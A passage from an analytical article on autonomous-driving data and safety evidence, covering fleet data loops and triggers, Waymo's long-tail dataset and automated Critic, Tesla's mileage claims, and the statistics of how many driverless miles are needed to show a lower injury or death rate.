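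An average error can hide worse performance even on fairly common manoeuvres. Turns made up 5.2% of NVIDIA's data. If the test data had the same mixture and the error on turns rose by 10%, a 1.1% improvement in lane keeping would offset that rise in the average.

Even a large training set also contains few examples of a rare situation. A situation that makes up one ten-thousandth of driving accounts for about 49 minutes of 8,192 hours. If the model learned each kind of situation separately, its error on this one would match that of a model trained on less than an hour of data, where error still falls steeply as data is added. Training on similar situations helps, as it did with the motorway obstacles, but the strangest situations have the fewest similar ones.

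Distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure of danger. A path that is half a metre off has the same error whether it deviates towards an empty lane or towards a cyclist. A model that brakes safely where the human driver swerved can have a larger error than one that swerves slightly too little and hits something.

A team therefore needs to measure its model's performance separately in each important rare situation, in closed loop and with enough test cases to detect a change. For the same reason, a total number of miles is hard to interpret without knowing what those miles contain and what kind of model will be trained on them. This applies to the 10 billion miles of driving data that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has named as a target.

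## How fleets find and select the data worth keeping

Most of what a fleet records is ordinary driving that its model already handles well. Storing and labelling all of it would be expensive and would barely improve the model, so developers look for the few clips worth keeping. They usually do this in a repeating cycle called the data loop. Software in the vehicle detects something unusual and saves a clip, then the developer retrains the model on that clip and others like it and sends the new version to the fleet.

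A large fleet owes most of its value to this loop, because it can collect rare events far faster than a few test cars can. But a mistake enters the loop only if a person or software notices it.

### From a hard brake to a new release

A trigger is a condition that makes a car save the last several seconds of sensor data. One example is a driver takeover, such as when a car driving itself under supervision heads for a ladder lying in the lane and the driver grabs the wheel. Hard braking is another common trigger. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) lists similar examples from ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when no component has failed: unexpected takeovers, emergency reactions by the system, and cases where the vehicle cannot continue and stops safely.

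Silent running, or "shadow mode", can collect useful clips without a dramatic event. A model plans a path from live sensor data but doesn't control the car. The software compares that path with the driver's and saves a clip if the two differ by more than a set amount. This lets a team test an unreleased model on thousands of roads without exposing anyone to its decisions. But the test is open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the model would have recovered from its own mistakes. Many disagreements are also harmless, since there is usually more than one good way to pass a parked van.

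The car then uploads the clip, within limits on storage, bandwidth and the use of personal data. A large model on the developer's computers labels it. This model has more time than the one in the car and can look ahead in the recording, so it can easily identify a vague shape 80 metres away by using frames recorded once the car reached it. One clip of a ladder is rarely enough to learn from, so engineers search for similar clips. Typically, a neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the engineers look for the clips whose numbers are closest to those of the original. They then retrain the car's model and run regression tests, which check that it hasn't become worse at a stored set of scenarios that earlier versions handled.

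| Step | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Mistakes that cause no braking, takeover or disagreement |
| Upload | Clips that the car deletes for lack of space or a connection, perhaps most often in remote areas |
| Automatic labelling | Objects that the labelling model doesn't recognise either |
| Search | The same danger with a different appearance, such as a mattress when the query is a ladder |
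| Retraining | Skills that decline as new examples displace old ones |
| Regression tests | New faults in situations outside the test set |

Regression tests can miss rare new failures. If a new version fails in one of every 10,000 situations that the old one handled, 1,000 tests drawn at random from those situations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure.

### How many rare events a fleet catches

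By late April 2026, Tesla's customers were driving roughly 29 million miles a day with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, engaged, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). FSD is Level 2 software, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. The number of events that a fleet of this size catches is

events caught per day = miles per day × events per mile × share that the trigger catches

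An event that happens once in 10 million miles will occur about three times a day in a fleet that drives about 30 million miles a day. A team with 100 test cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would wait about 500 days for one.

| The event happens once in | 29 million miles a day, perfect trigger | Same fleet, trigger catches 10% | 100 test cars, perfect trigger | Same cars, trigger catches 10% |
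|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 290 a day | 29 a day | one in 5 days | one in 50 days |
| 10 million miles | 2.9 a day | one in 3.4 days | one in 500 days | one in 14 years |
| 1 billion miles | one in 34 days | one in 11 months | one in 137 years | one in 1,370 years |

To collect 1,000 examples of the 10-million-mile event, the large fleet needs just under a year with a perfect trigger and more than nine years with one that catches 10% of events. Doubling the share of events the trigger catches shortens collection as much as doubling the fleet, and probably costs much less.

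Loosening the trigger catches the event more often but also collects more irrelevant clips. If the 10% trigger also fired on something ordinary once every 500 miles, the fleet would send 58,000 clips a day. Only about one in 200,000 would show the event, and a person, or more likely a model, would still have to find it.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

A car passes a parked van at 50 km/h without detecting the child standing behind it. The child stays still, so the car doesn't brake and the driver doesn't intervene. If the silent model also misses the child, its planned path matches the car's, and the car saves no data from the encounter.

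Comparing a driver with a model helps only if they make mistakes at different times. If each misses 5% of some hazard, independently, both miss it in only 0.25% of cases. But fog that hides a hazard from one can also hide it from the other. In the worst case they miss the same 5%, so there is never a disagreement to record.

A labelling model can find some of these mistakes with hindsight, but only in recordings that it receives. A team should therefore also upload some driving at random, to find common mistakes that the triggers miss. One random mile in every 100,000 would give Tesla 290 miles a day to review. At that rate, a mistake that happens once every 1,000 miles would take a few days to find, on average, but one that happens once every 10 million miles would take about 94 years.

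### Choosing what to label and train on

Even after the triggers have done their work, a team may have far more clips than it can use. In active learning, the current model helps to choose the next ones. A common method trains several copies of the model from different random starting points and has them all predict a path for each unlabelled clip. The spread of their predictions is

*u*(*x*) = (1 ÷ *K*) × Σ |*fₖ*(*x*) − *f̄*(*x*)|²

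Here *K* is the number of copies, *fₖ*(*x*) is the path that copy *k* predicts for clip *x*, and *f̄*(*x*) is their average. The team labels the clips with the largest spread, retrains and repeats. This focuses labeling on clips where the model is uncertain, but some of those clips are just ambiguous, for example because of a smeared lens. The method also misses clips on which every copy is confidently wrong.

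Deduplication removes clips that are nearly the same as ones already in the set, such as repeated waits at the same red light. The software usually compares the same lists of numbers it uses for searching and drops any clip that is too close to one it has kept. This can remove useful clips, because two scenes can look alike but call for different driving. For example, a street with a child at the kerb may differ from the empty street in only a few dozen pixels.

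Reweighting keeps the clips but changes how much each counts in training:

total error = Σ *wᵢ* × *errorᵢ*

If 20 clips show a cyclist in spray at night and each has a weight of 500 in training, they count as much as 10,000 ordinary clips. They still show only 20 cyclists, so the model may memorise those and learn little that applies to others.

Experiments by Dimlioglu's and Zheng's teams showed that targeted selection can greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but both teams had to know the domains or the weak manoeuvre in advance.

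### Selected data give the wrong rates

Data selected for training is an unrepresentative sample of traffic, and the distortion can be large. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 left turns on rainy nights and meets a cyclist in 1,000 of them. The fleet's recording trigger saves half the turns with a cyclist and 2% of the others, which gives 500 clips with a cyclist and 1,980 without. Cyclists appear in 20% of the clips but only 1% of the turns.

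A team that knows how likely the trigger was to save each clip can correct for this. It counts each clip as 1 ÷ *π*, where *π* is that probability:

500 ÷ 0.5 + 1,980 ÷ 0.02 = 1,000 + 99,000

This recovers the true numbers. But *π* is hard to determine for rare events, and the correction becomes erratic when *π* is small, because one clip with *π* = 0.001 stands for 1,000 events. If *π* is zero, as with the unseen child, no weight can correct for the omission. Deduplicated data are even worse for some purposes. If each type of event appears only once after deduplication, the Good-Turing formula estimates a missing mass of 100%, however complete the set is.

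Developers need the true rates of hazardous scenarios because the assessment of remaining risk under ISO 21448 depends partly on how probable those scenarios are. Reichenbächer and colleagues, at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, propose a way to measure these rates in customers' cars without triggers. The car's software would describe every drive as a series of actions by each road user, for example "changes to the right lane, then slows". A short formula with six coefficients could describe the movement during an action. These descriptions take up far less data than video, so a fleet might be able to report all of its driving instead of selected moments. The project did not include sending the data from the cars, and the researchers had not yet decided how to represent the resulting probabilities. The descriptions would also omit anything the system has no category for, such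 as a police officer's gesture.

### What Waymo found in 6.4 million miles

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 4,021 segments from Waymo's driving logs, each 20 seconds long, for testing end-to-end models on long-tail situations. Waymo's researchers selected the segments using written rules and Google's Gemini, a multimodal language model. The rules cover categories such as roadworks, cyclists and debris, with criteria like "cyclists losing control nearby". The researchers applied these rules to automatic labels of road users, their tracks and their predicted movements, and used Gemini to search for rare objects.

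In a case study of 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Although the search used a rich set of labels, human reviewers rejected 70% of those miles as false alarms, leaving about 0.03% of the original total. The number of long-tail miles the search missed is unknown. Checking would take a lot of work, because 10,000 random miles would contain only about three miles of the kind the search found.

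A share of 0.03% is roughly one mile in 3,000, or about three miles a year for somebody who drives 10,000. The driving in the dataset is therefore rare compared with an ordinary commute but common compared with an event that happens once in 10 million miles. The dataset may include some of those events too, but the percentage doesn't show how many.

The scoring relies on human judgment, not just distance from the human driver's path. For each segment, people pick the moment that demands a decision. A model generates up to 64 possible paths, software narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12, and raters choose three that represent different decisions. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a serious fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one path in every segment must score 6 or more, the threshold for an acceptable path.

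A model's path earns the rating of a path it stays close to. At higher speeds, "close" after three seconds means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise, and after five seconds it means 1.8 and 7.2 metres. The tolerances shrink to half at walking pace. Outside them the score drops quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(*e* − 1)

Here *e* is the error divided by the tolerance, using whichever direction gives the larger ratio. A path 1.2 metres to the side of a 10-point path after three seconds scores 6.3. The Rater Feedback Score takes the best match among the three paths at each of the two times, averages the results, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

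Because of that minimum, a high average score can hide dangerous driving. A model that drives perfectly in 95% of segments and into a pedestrian in the other 5% would average 9.7. The score is also open-loop, like the distance measures it improves on, but it does measure something different. One entry, WayNet, had one of the smallest average distances from the recorded paths but a much lower rater score than most entries.

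These are the entries from 2025 whose training data Xu and colleagues list:

| Entry | Method | Driving data used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Multimodal language model | WOD-E2E and CoVLA | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion (refines random paths step by step) | WOD-E2E and nuPlan | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Multimodal language model | WOD-E2E only | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | WOD-E2E and three other sets | 7.717 |
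| AutoVLA | Multimodal language model | WOD-E2E, nuPlan and nuScenes | 7.556 |

More datasets didn't guarantee a better score, although the entries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of data. Poutine's developers also used the Rater Feedback Score itself as the reward in reinforcement learning, an advantage that has little to do with data. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that models built on language models vary more on this benchmark than simpler ones.

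Fine-tuning a baseline model on the mined WOD-E2E training segments raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22 on a similar internal test set. Adding more cameras gave another 0.08, and sampling several answers gave 0.09. The gain from the mined data is small, and without a comparison against the same amount of unselected driving, we can't tell how much of it came from selection.

### Waymo's automated critic

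Driver takeovers are one of the best triggers for saving data, but a driverless car has no driver to take over. Waymo instead uses a model called the Critic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes it as an automated reviewer of the millions of road miles that its cars cover each week and of tens of billions of simulated miles. The Critic flags unsafe or illegal driving, clumsy turns and uncomfortable braking, so engineers can concentrate on the most complicated cases.

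Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a large "teacher" version of the Critic trains smaller "student" versions to review the driving logs, because the teacher takes too much computing to run on all of them. When the students flag poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives from the same event and trains the driving software on those, since a model that imitated the recording would learn to repeat the mistake. Waymo then runs the new version in the simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone, and releases the update if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

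The August post argues that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". The concern is reasonable, and Waymo's design only partly addresses it. According to the 2025 post, the driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one foundation model. If that model has never learned what a particular hand signal means, the car may ignore the signal and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Waymo's description of the Critic gives no figure for how much bad driving it misses. Having people review a random sample of the drives the Critic passed would be a useful check.

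### The 10-billion-mile claim

In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that a car needs about 10 billion miles of training data before it can drive safely without supervision, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* reports that he was replying to a post about NVIDIA's self-driving plans, which Tesla's supporters had dismissed because NVIDIA was far behind in real-world training. Tesla's counter showed a little over 7 billion miles at the time.

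Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) took this as an increase from an earlier estimate of 6 billion. But the 6 billion had a different purpose. Musk (2016), in *Master Plan, Part Deux*, expected that worldwide regulatory approval would take "something on the order of 6 billion miles (10 billion km)", and he later repeated the figure for the same purpose, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles*. The 2016 figure is about evidence for regulators and the 2026 figure is about training. (Both contain the number 10 billion, in different units, which may be a coincidence.)

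Musk gave no derivation for either number, and Tesla does not appear to have published one since. CleanTechnica asked whether the 10 billion had any basis or just sounded good. A derivation would have to state how rare an event the model must learn, how many examples it needs and what share of them the fleet captures. If an event happens once in 10 million miles, 10 billion miles would contain about 1,000 cases. If the model needs 1,000 examples and the trigger captures 10% of cases, the requirement rises to 100 billion miles. The requirement also depends on the model, since a larger network can reach the same error with less data.

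It isn't clear which miles Musk meant. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Approaching 9 Billion Miles* (2026), a blog post by a seller of Tesla accessories, reports a Tesla commentator's view that he meant manually driven miles, which the network learns from, and not miles with FSD engaged. Musk's wording allows this reading, but most news coverage compared the target with Tesla's public counter, which counts FSD miles. According to *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*, an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, the counter is based on trip distances and driving modes that cars report when parked. A mile on the counter therefore need not have given Tesla any video, let alone video used for training.

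In May, Tesla's FSD mileage passed the 10 billion miles that Musk had said "safe unsupervised" driving would take. Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD* puts the total at 10.03 billion miles, 3.7 billion of them in cities, and notes that customers' cars were still Level 2. In July, Tesla's head of AI software reported 380,000 unsupervised miles for the company's own Robotaxi service (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

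Musk said in April that customers would "probably" get unsupervised driving in the last quarter of the year, but in October Tesla moved the date to the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that owners would first add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, so the cars would drive unsupervised only in the small areas where that service runs. This is a Level 4 plan, far short of the Level 5 ability to drive anywhere.

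By late November, FSD had driven 18 billion supervised miles, 7.17 billion of them in cities. On 3 December, while FSD still required an attentive driver, Musk told shareholders that Tesla was "very close" to letting owners fall asleep and wake up at their destination (Teslarati, *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on*, 2026).

The total of supervised miles has been a poor guide to when customers' cars would drive unsupervised. This doesn't strictly refute Musk, who said that 10 billion miles were needed, not that they would be enough. If he meant manual miles, the supervised total is irrelevant to his claim.

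### Fleet size against raw mileage

Tesla drivers covered about 6 million miles with FSD in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). Electrek is sceptical of the 10-billion-mile threshold but still considers the fleet a source of data that no competitor can match. The best argument for a large fleet is speed. Once engineers know that their model confuses a road worker's sign with a fixed one, they can send the cars a trigger for that scene. They may then have hundreds of examples within days, while a hundred test cars could take years to collect them.

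The total of 18 billion miles is much less informative. It combines miles driven on several years of software versions, and an old version's mistakes may reveal little about the current one. About 60% of the miles were outside cities. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and they may leave it off where they trust it least. When they take over early, the recording doesn't show what the software would have done next.

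Waymo takes this last argument further, saying that no amount of simulation, manual driving or supervised testing can replace experience with the car fully in charge. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company's head of onboard software also rejects the idea that more data and smarter models offer a shortcut. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so, since it leads in driverless miles. Still, it runs driverless services after about 200 million such miles, a small fraction of Tesla's supervised total. This shows that Level 4 doesn't take 10 billion miles, but not how many Level 5 would take, because Waymo's cars operate in mapped areas and use lidar and radar as well as cameras.

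Some of the obstacles are in the hardware rather than the mileage. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Musk conceded in April that cars with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer would never drive unsupervised. He has since said that Hardware 3 has about an eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor.

Some of the improvements may not come from fleet mileage either. Tesla claims that version 15 of FSD, released to a first group of customers in November, handles safety-critical cases 25 times better. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that the company credits a new image-processing network trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla hasn't defined the critical interventions it counted or given the baseline for the 25-fold figure, so the size of the gain is unknown.

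Additional miles also reveal fewer and fewer new situations. If the frequencies of driving situations followed a power law with an exponent of 2, going from 10 billion to 18 billion miles would reduce the missing mass by only about a quarter, even if Tesla had kept and studied the data from every mile. The number of distinct rare events Tesla has captured, along with an estimate of the share its triggers miss, would be a far better measure of its data coverage than mileage.

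## How many road miles safety validation needs

The mileage totals companies publish can also be evidence of safety, but how much they prove depends mostly on how rare the outcome is. A few million driverless miles are enough to compare injury rates with those of human drivers. Deaths are so rare that the same comparison would take hundreds of millions of miles without one, and proving a modest improvement would take billions. The miles must also be driven with the software and in the kinds of places the claim covers, which is hard to arrange for a vehicle meant to drive anywhere.

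### Miles without a death

Suppose that deaths occur at a rate of *r* per mile, independently of each other. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*rn*). To show with confidence *C* that the rate is below *r*, a team has to drive so far that a vehicle with rate *r* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of such a clean record:

*e*^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C*, which gives *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *r*

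The same formula gives the number of samples needed to rule out an undiscovered type of scenario. At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the team needs about 3 ÷ *r* miles.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this bound to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They used the national rate because their figures are for a Level 5 vehicle, so the miles would have to resemble American driving as a whole, including rural highways and snow.

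The 95% confidence level means that a vehicle with the same death rate as the average human driver would pass this test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the vehicle is safe. Safer vehicles often fail too. One with half the human death rate has about a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate would still fail about a quarter of the time.

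### What one death adds

If *k* deaths occur, the team needs enough miles that a vehicle with rate *r* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of *k* deaths or fewer:

Σ *e*^(−*rn*)(*rn*)^*i* ÷ *i*! = 1 − *C* (summed from *i* = 0 to *k*)

| Deaths during the count | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
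| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

One death during the test raises the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million. A team should decide in advance how many deaths its test will allow, because extending the test after a death gives an unsafe vehicle a second chance to pass. A vehicle exactly at the human fatality rate has a 5% chance of passing at 275 million miles. If the team is willing to extend the test to 435 million miles after a single death, the vehicle's overall chance of passing rises to about 7.6%, and further extensions raise it again.

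### Why a 20% improvement takes billions of miles

Showing that a vehicle is 20% safer than human drivers means distinguishing a rate of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles from the human rate of 1.09. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer vehicle about 43. Chance alone often moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so even 5 billion miles is barely enough.

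Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

*n* = *λ* × [(*z*₁ + *z*₂) ÷ (*H* − *λ*)]²

Here *H* is the human rate and *λ* is the vehicle's true rate. With *z*₁ = 1.645, the chance of wrongly declaring the vehicle safer is at most 5%. The value of *z*₂ sets the chance of recognising a vehicle that really is safer. With *z*₂ = 0, that chance is 50% and the formula gives 5 billion miles. Raising the chance to 80% requires *z*₂ = 0.842 and 11.3 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 cars about 500 years. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

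The published numbers are correct for the formula, but the formula is an approximation that works best when the count exceeds about 30. It is too optimistic for large improvements, which would produce few deaths. An exact calculation, again with 95% confidence and at least an 80% chance of success, gives higher figures:

| True reduction in the death rate | Miles by the formula | Miles by exact calculation |
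|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.3 billion | about 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | about 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 180 million | about 580 million |

The formula's answer for an 80% reduction can't be right, since it is below the 275 million miles that a fleet needs even with no deaths. Still, it takes far fewer miles to show that a vehicle is much safer than human drivers than to show that it is slightly safer.

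### Injuries and crashes need far fewer miles

The same formulas give much smaller numbers for commoner outcomes. These are Kalra and Paddock's results, and all nine check out:

| Miles needed to show at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than this, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
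| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A tester who confuses crashes with crashed vehicles can be wrong by a factor of almost two. According to Waymo's Safety Impact page, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi operator counts every crash that involves one of its own vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Kalra and Paddock's rate of 190 per 100 million miles counts crashes, so using it as a benchmark would make a robotaxi fleet look worse than it is.

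### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo is the only company with enough published driverless miles for a useful comparison. It had driven 271.3 million miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. With this correction, Waymo's injury rate is 82% below the human rate. Without it, the difference would still be about 74%.

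The adjustment for location is more important. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, and those in Phoenix have 1.95. A robotaxi with three per million would be 55% better than human drivers in the first city and 54% worse in the second. Waymo therefore weights the human rate of each area by the share of its own miles there:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area *a*) × (human crash rate in area *a*)

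| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts are derived from Waymo's published crash reductions. The intervals are based on those counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they leave out any error in the benchmark. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

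The reduction also varies widely by crash type. Waymo's vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark prediction of 404, a 96% reduction. They had 88 in front-to-rear collisions, compared with a prediction of 169, a 48% reduction.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, published by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo's summary gives reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* also reports an 85% reduction in crashes with suspected serious injuries. With almost five times as many miles, the reductions are now 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The similarity is reassuring, but the newer total includes the older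 miles, and Waymo's own researchers did both calculations.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. Companies must report any physical contact to NHTSA, while human drivers rarely call the police about a scratch. For their paper, *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS researchers therefore read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes.

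IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. That is a 68% reduction, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 76% based on the 64 crashes. For injury crashes, IIHS found an 81% reduction, very close to Waymo's own figure.

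The results for single cities vary much more. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports on its own page 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other because they cover different periods and outcomes, but anyone quoting either should specify the outcome.

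IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available (Carrier Management, 2026). IIHS's president has also warned that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

The same article reports several objections to Waymo's figures, including that Waymo's mileage is small compared with the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. This objection is weak because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo has had, and 183 injury crashes are plenty.

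Critics have a better objection to the human benchmark, which is that it includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on driving as it is today. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. The data are good evidence that replacing average driving with Waymo's reduces injuries on the streets studied, but much weaker evidence that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car.

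### What 271 million miles show about deaths

At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's vehicles had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper 95% bound on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. With one death, the bound would be 1.75.

On its page, Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that seriously injure someone, and does not claim that these miles were free of deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to separate the two. At most three crashes in that category could have been fatal.

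The national rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo's fleet because it includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against using a national average. If the right death rate for city streets were half the national one, Waymo would need 550 million miles without a death. The 2013 rate is also old, and Kalra and Paddock note that the national rate had already fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death is indirect evidence that Waymo also has a lower death rate than human drivers. If deaths make up the same share of these crashes for both, Waymo's death rate is far lower. But Waymo's share could be higher if, for example, a rare fault left its vehicles at full speed in the few crashes they don't avoid, and three crashes are too few to tell whether it is.

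### Tesla's three totals

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Its Robotaxi service's total rose from 380,000 unsupervised miles in July 2026 to one million on 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether this figure includes supervised rides or testing before the service opened.

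The two later totals may well cover different kinds of miles. Tesla added about 100,000 unsupervised miles a week between July and September, and reaching 10 million by December would have taken almost 700,000 a week. The fleet was growing quickly, so that rate is possible, but including supervised miles in the December total would also explain the jump.

The table shows how high the death rate could still be, at 95% confidence, if nobody had died in any of these miles:

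| Total | Bound on deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with the human rate of 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 380,000 unsupervised miles | 788 | 720 times |
| Tesla, 1 million unsupervised miles | 300 | 275 times |
| Tesla, 10 million "autonomous" miles | 30 | 27 times |
| Waymo, 271.3 million driverless miles | 1.10 | about the same |

Tesla's totals are all too small to show anything useful about deaths, and 380,000 miles is also too few for injuries. Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in those miles but has not defined the term. If it means crashes with an injury, human drivers would have had 1.2 on average over that distance, and a 29% chance of none, at Waymo's Austin benchmark of 3.25 per million miles. Ten million driverless miles would be enough to assess injuries, because human drivers would have had about 32 injury crashes over that distance. Tesla could make a meaningful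 claim about injuries from its December total if it published how many of the miles were driverless and how many people were hurt.

### Miles that don't add up

All these calculations assume a constant crash rate, but developers change the software while the miles accumulate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the same version of the software. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in its latest quarter. If it released a major version every quarter, each version would collect enough miles to judge its serious-injury rate, but the upper bound on its death rate would be no lower than 6 per 100 million miles. A bad release can also be hard to detect in a cumulative rate. If a new version doubled the injury rate for 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to Waymo's 183.

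Miles driven in one city are weak evidence about safety in another. Waymo had no crashes with serious injury or death in either Los Angeles or Atlanta, and its page reports a 100% reduction for both. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's record there is good evidence that it is safer. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. To show separately for each of 50 regions that a Level 5 vehicle's death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, a developer would need almost 14 billion miles in total without a death.

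Crashes in a fleet may not be independent either. A human driver's lapse doesn't make other drivers more likely to crash, but thousands of robotaxis share the same software and its faults. If each fault causes five deaths on average before the developer finds and fixes it, faults occur a fifth as often as deaths. For a given death rate, the chance of a clean record then rises from *e*^(−*rn*) to *e*^(−*rn*/5), so the developer needs five times as many miles, about 1.4 billion instead of 275 million. Five is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true number until faults have occurred.

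*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers assessors who doubt that one mile is independent of the next. Under some conditions, a few failures let confidence in the vehicle eventually approach 100%. A plausible reason is that isolated failures between long failure-free stretches suggest that failures don't cluster, whereas a perfect record can't show whether they would. More failures still require more testing, and consecutive failures require more than isolated ones.

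### Combining miles with prior evidence

The zero-event bound does not account for anything the developer knew before road testing began. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge as a "prior", a probability distribution over possible crash rates, and update it as miles accumulate. But with few or no crashes, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and an assessor can rarely justify the full distribution.

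In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require the assessor to state only a confidence *θ* that the vehicle meets an engineering goal *ε*, for instance 90% confidence that it is 100 times safer than human drivers. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

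With no deaths, this worst case has a probability *θ* that the rate is exactly *ε* and a probability 1 − *θ* that it lies just above *p*, the limit the assessor wants to prove. A vehicle barely worse than *p* is the hardest bad vehicle to detect, because a much worse one would soon have a fatal crash. For small rates, the miles needed for confidence *C* come to about

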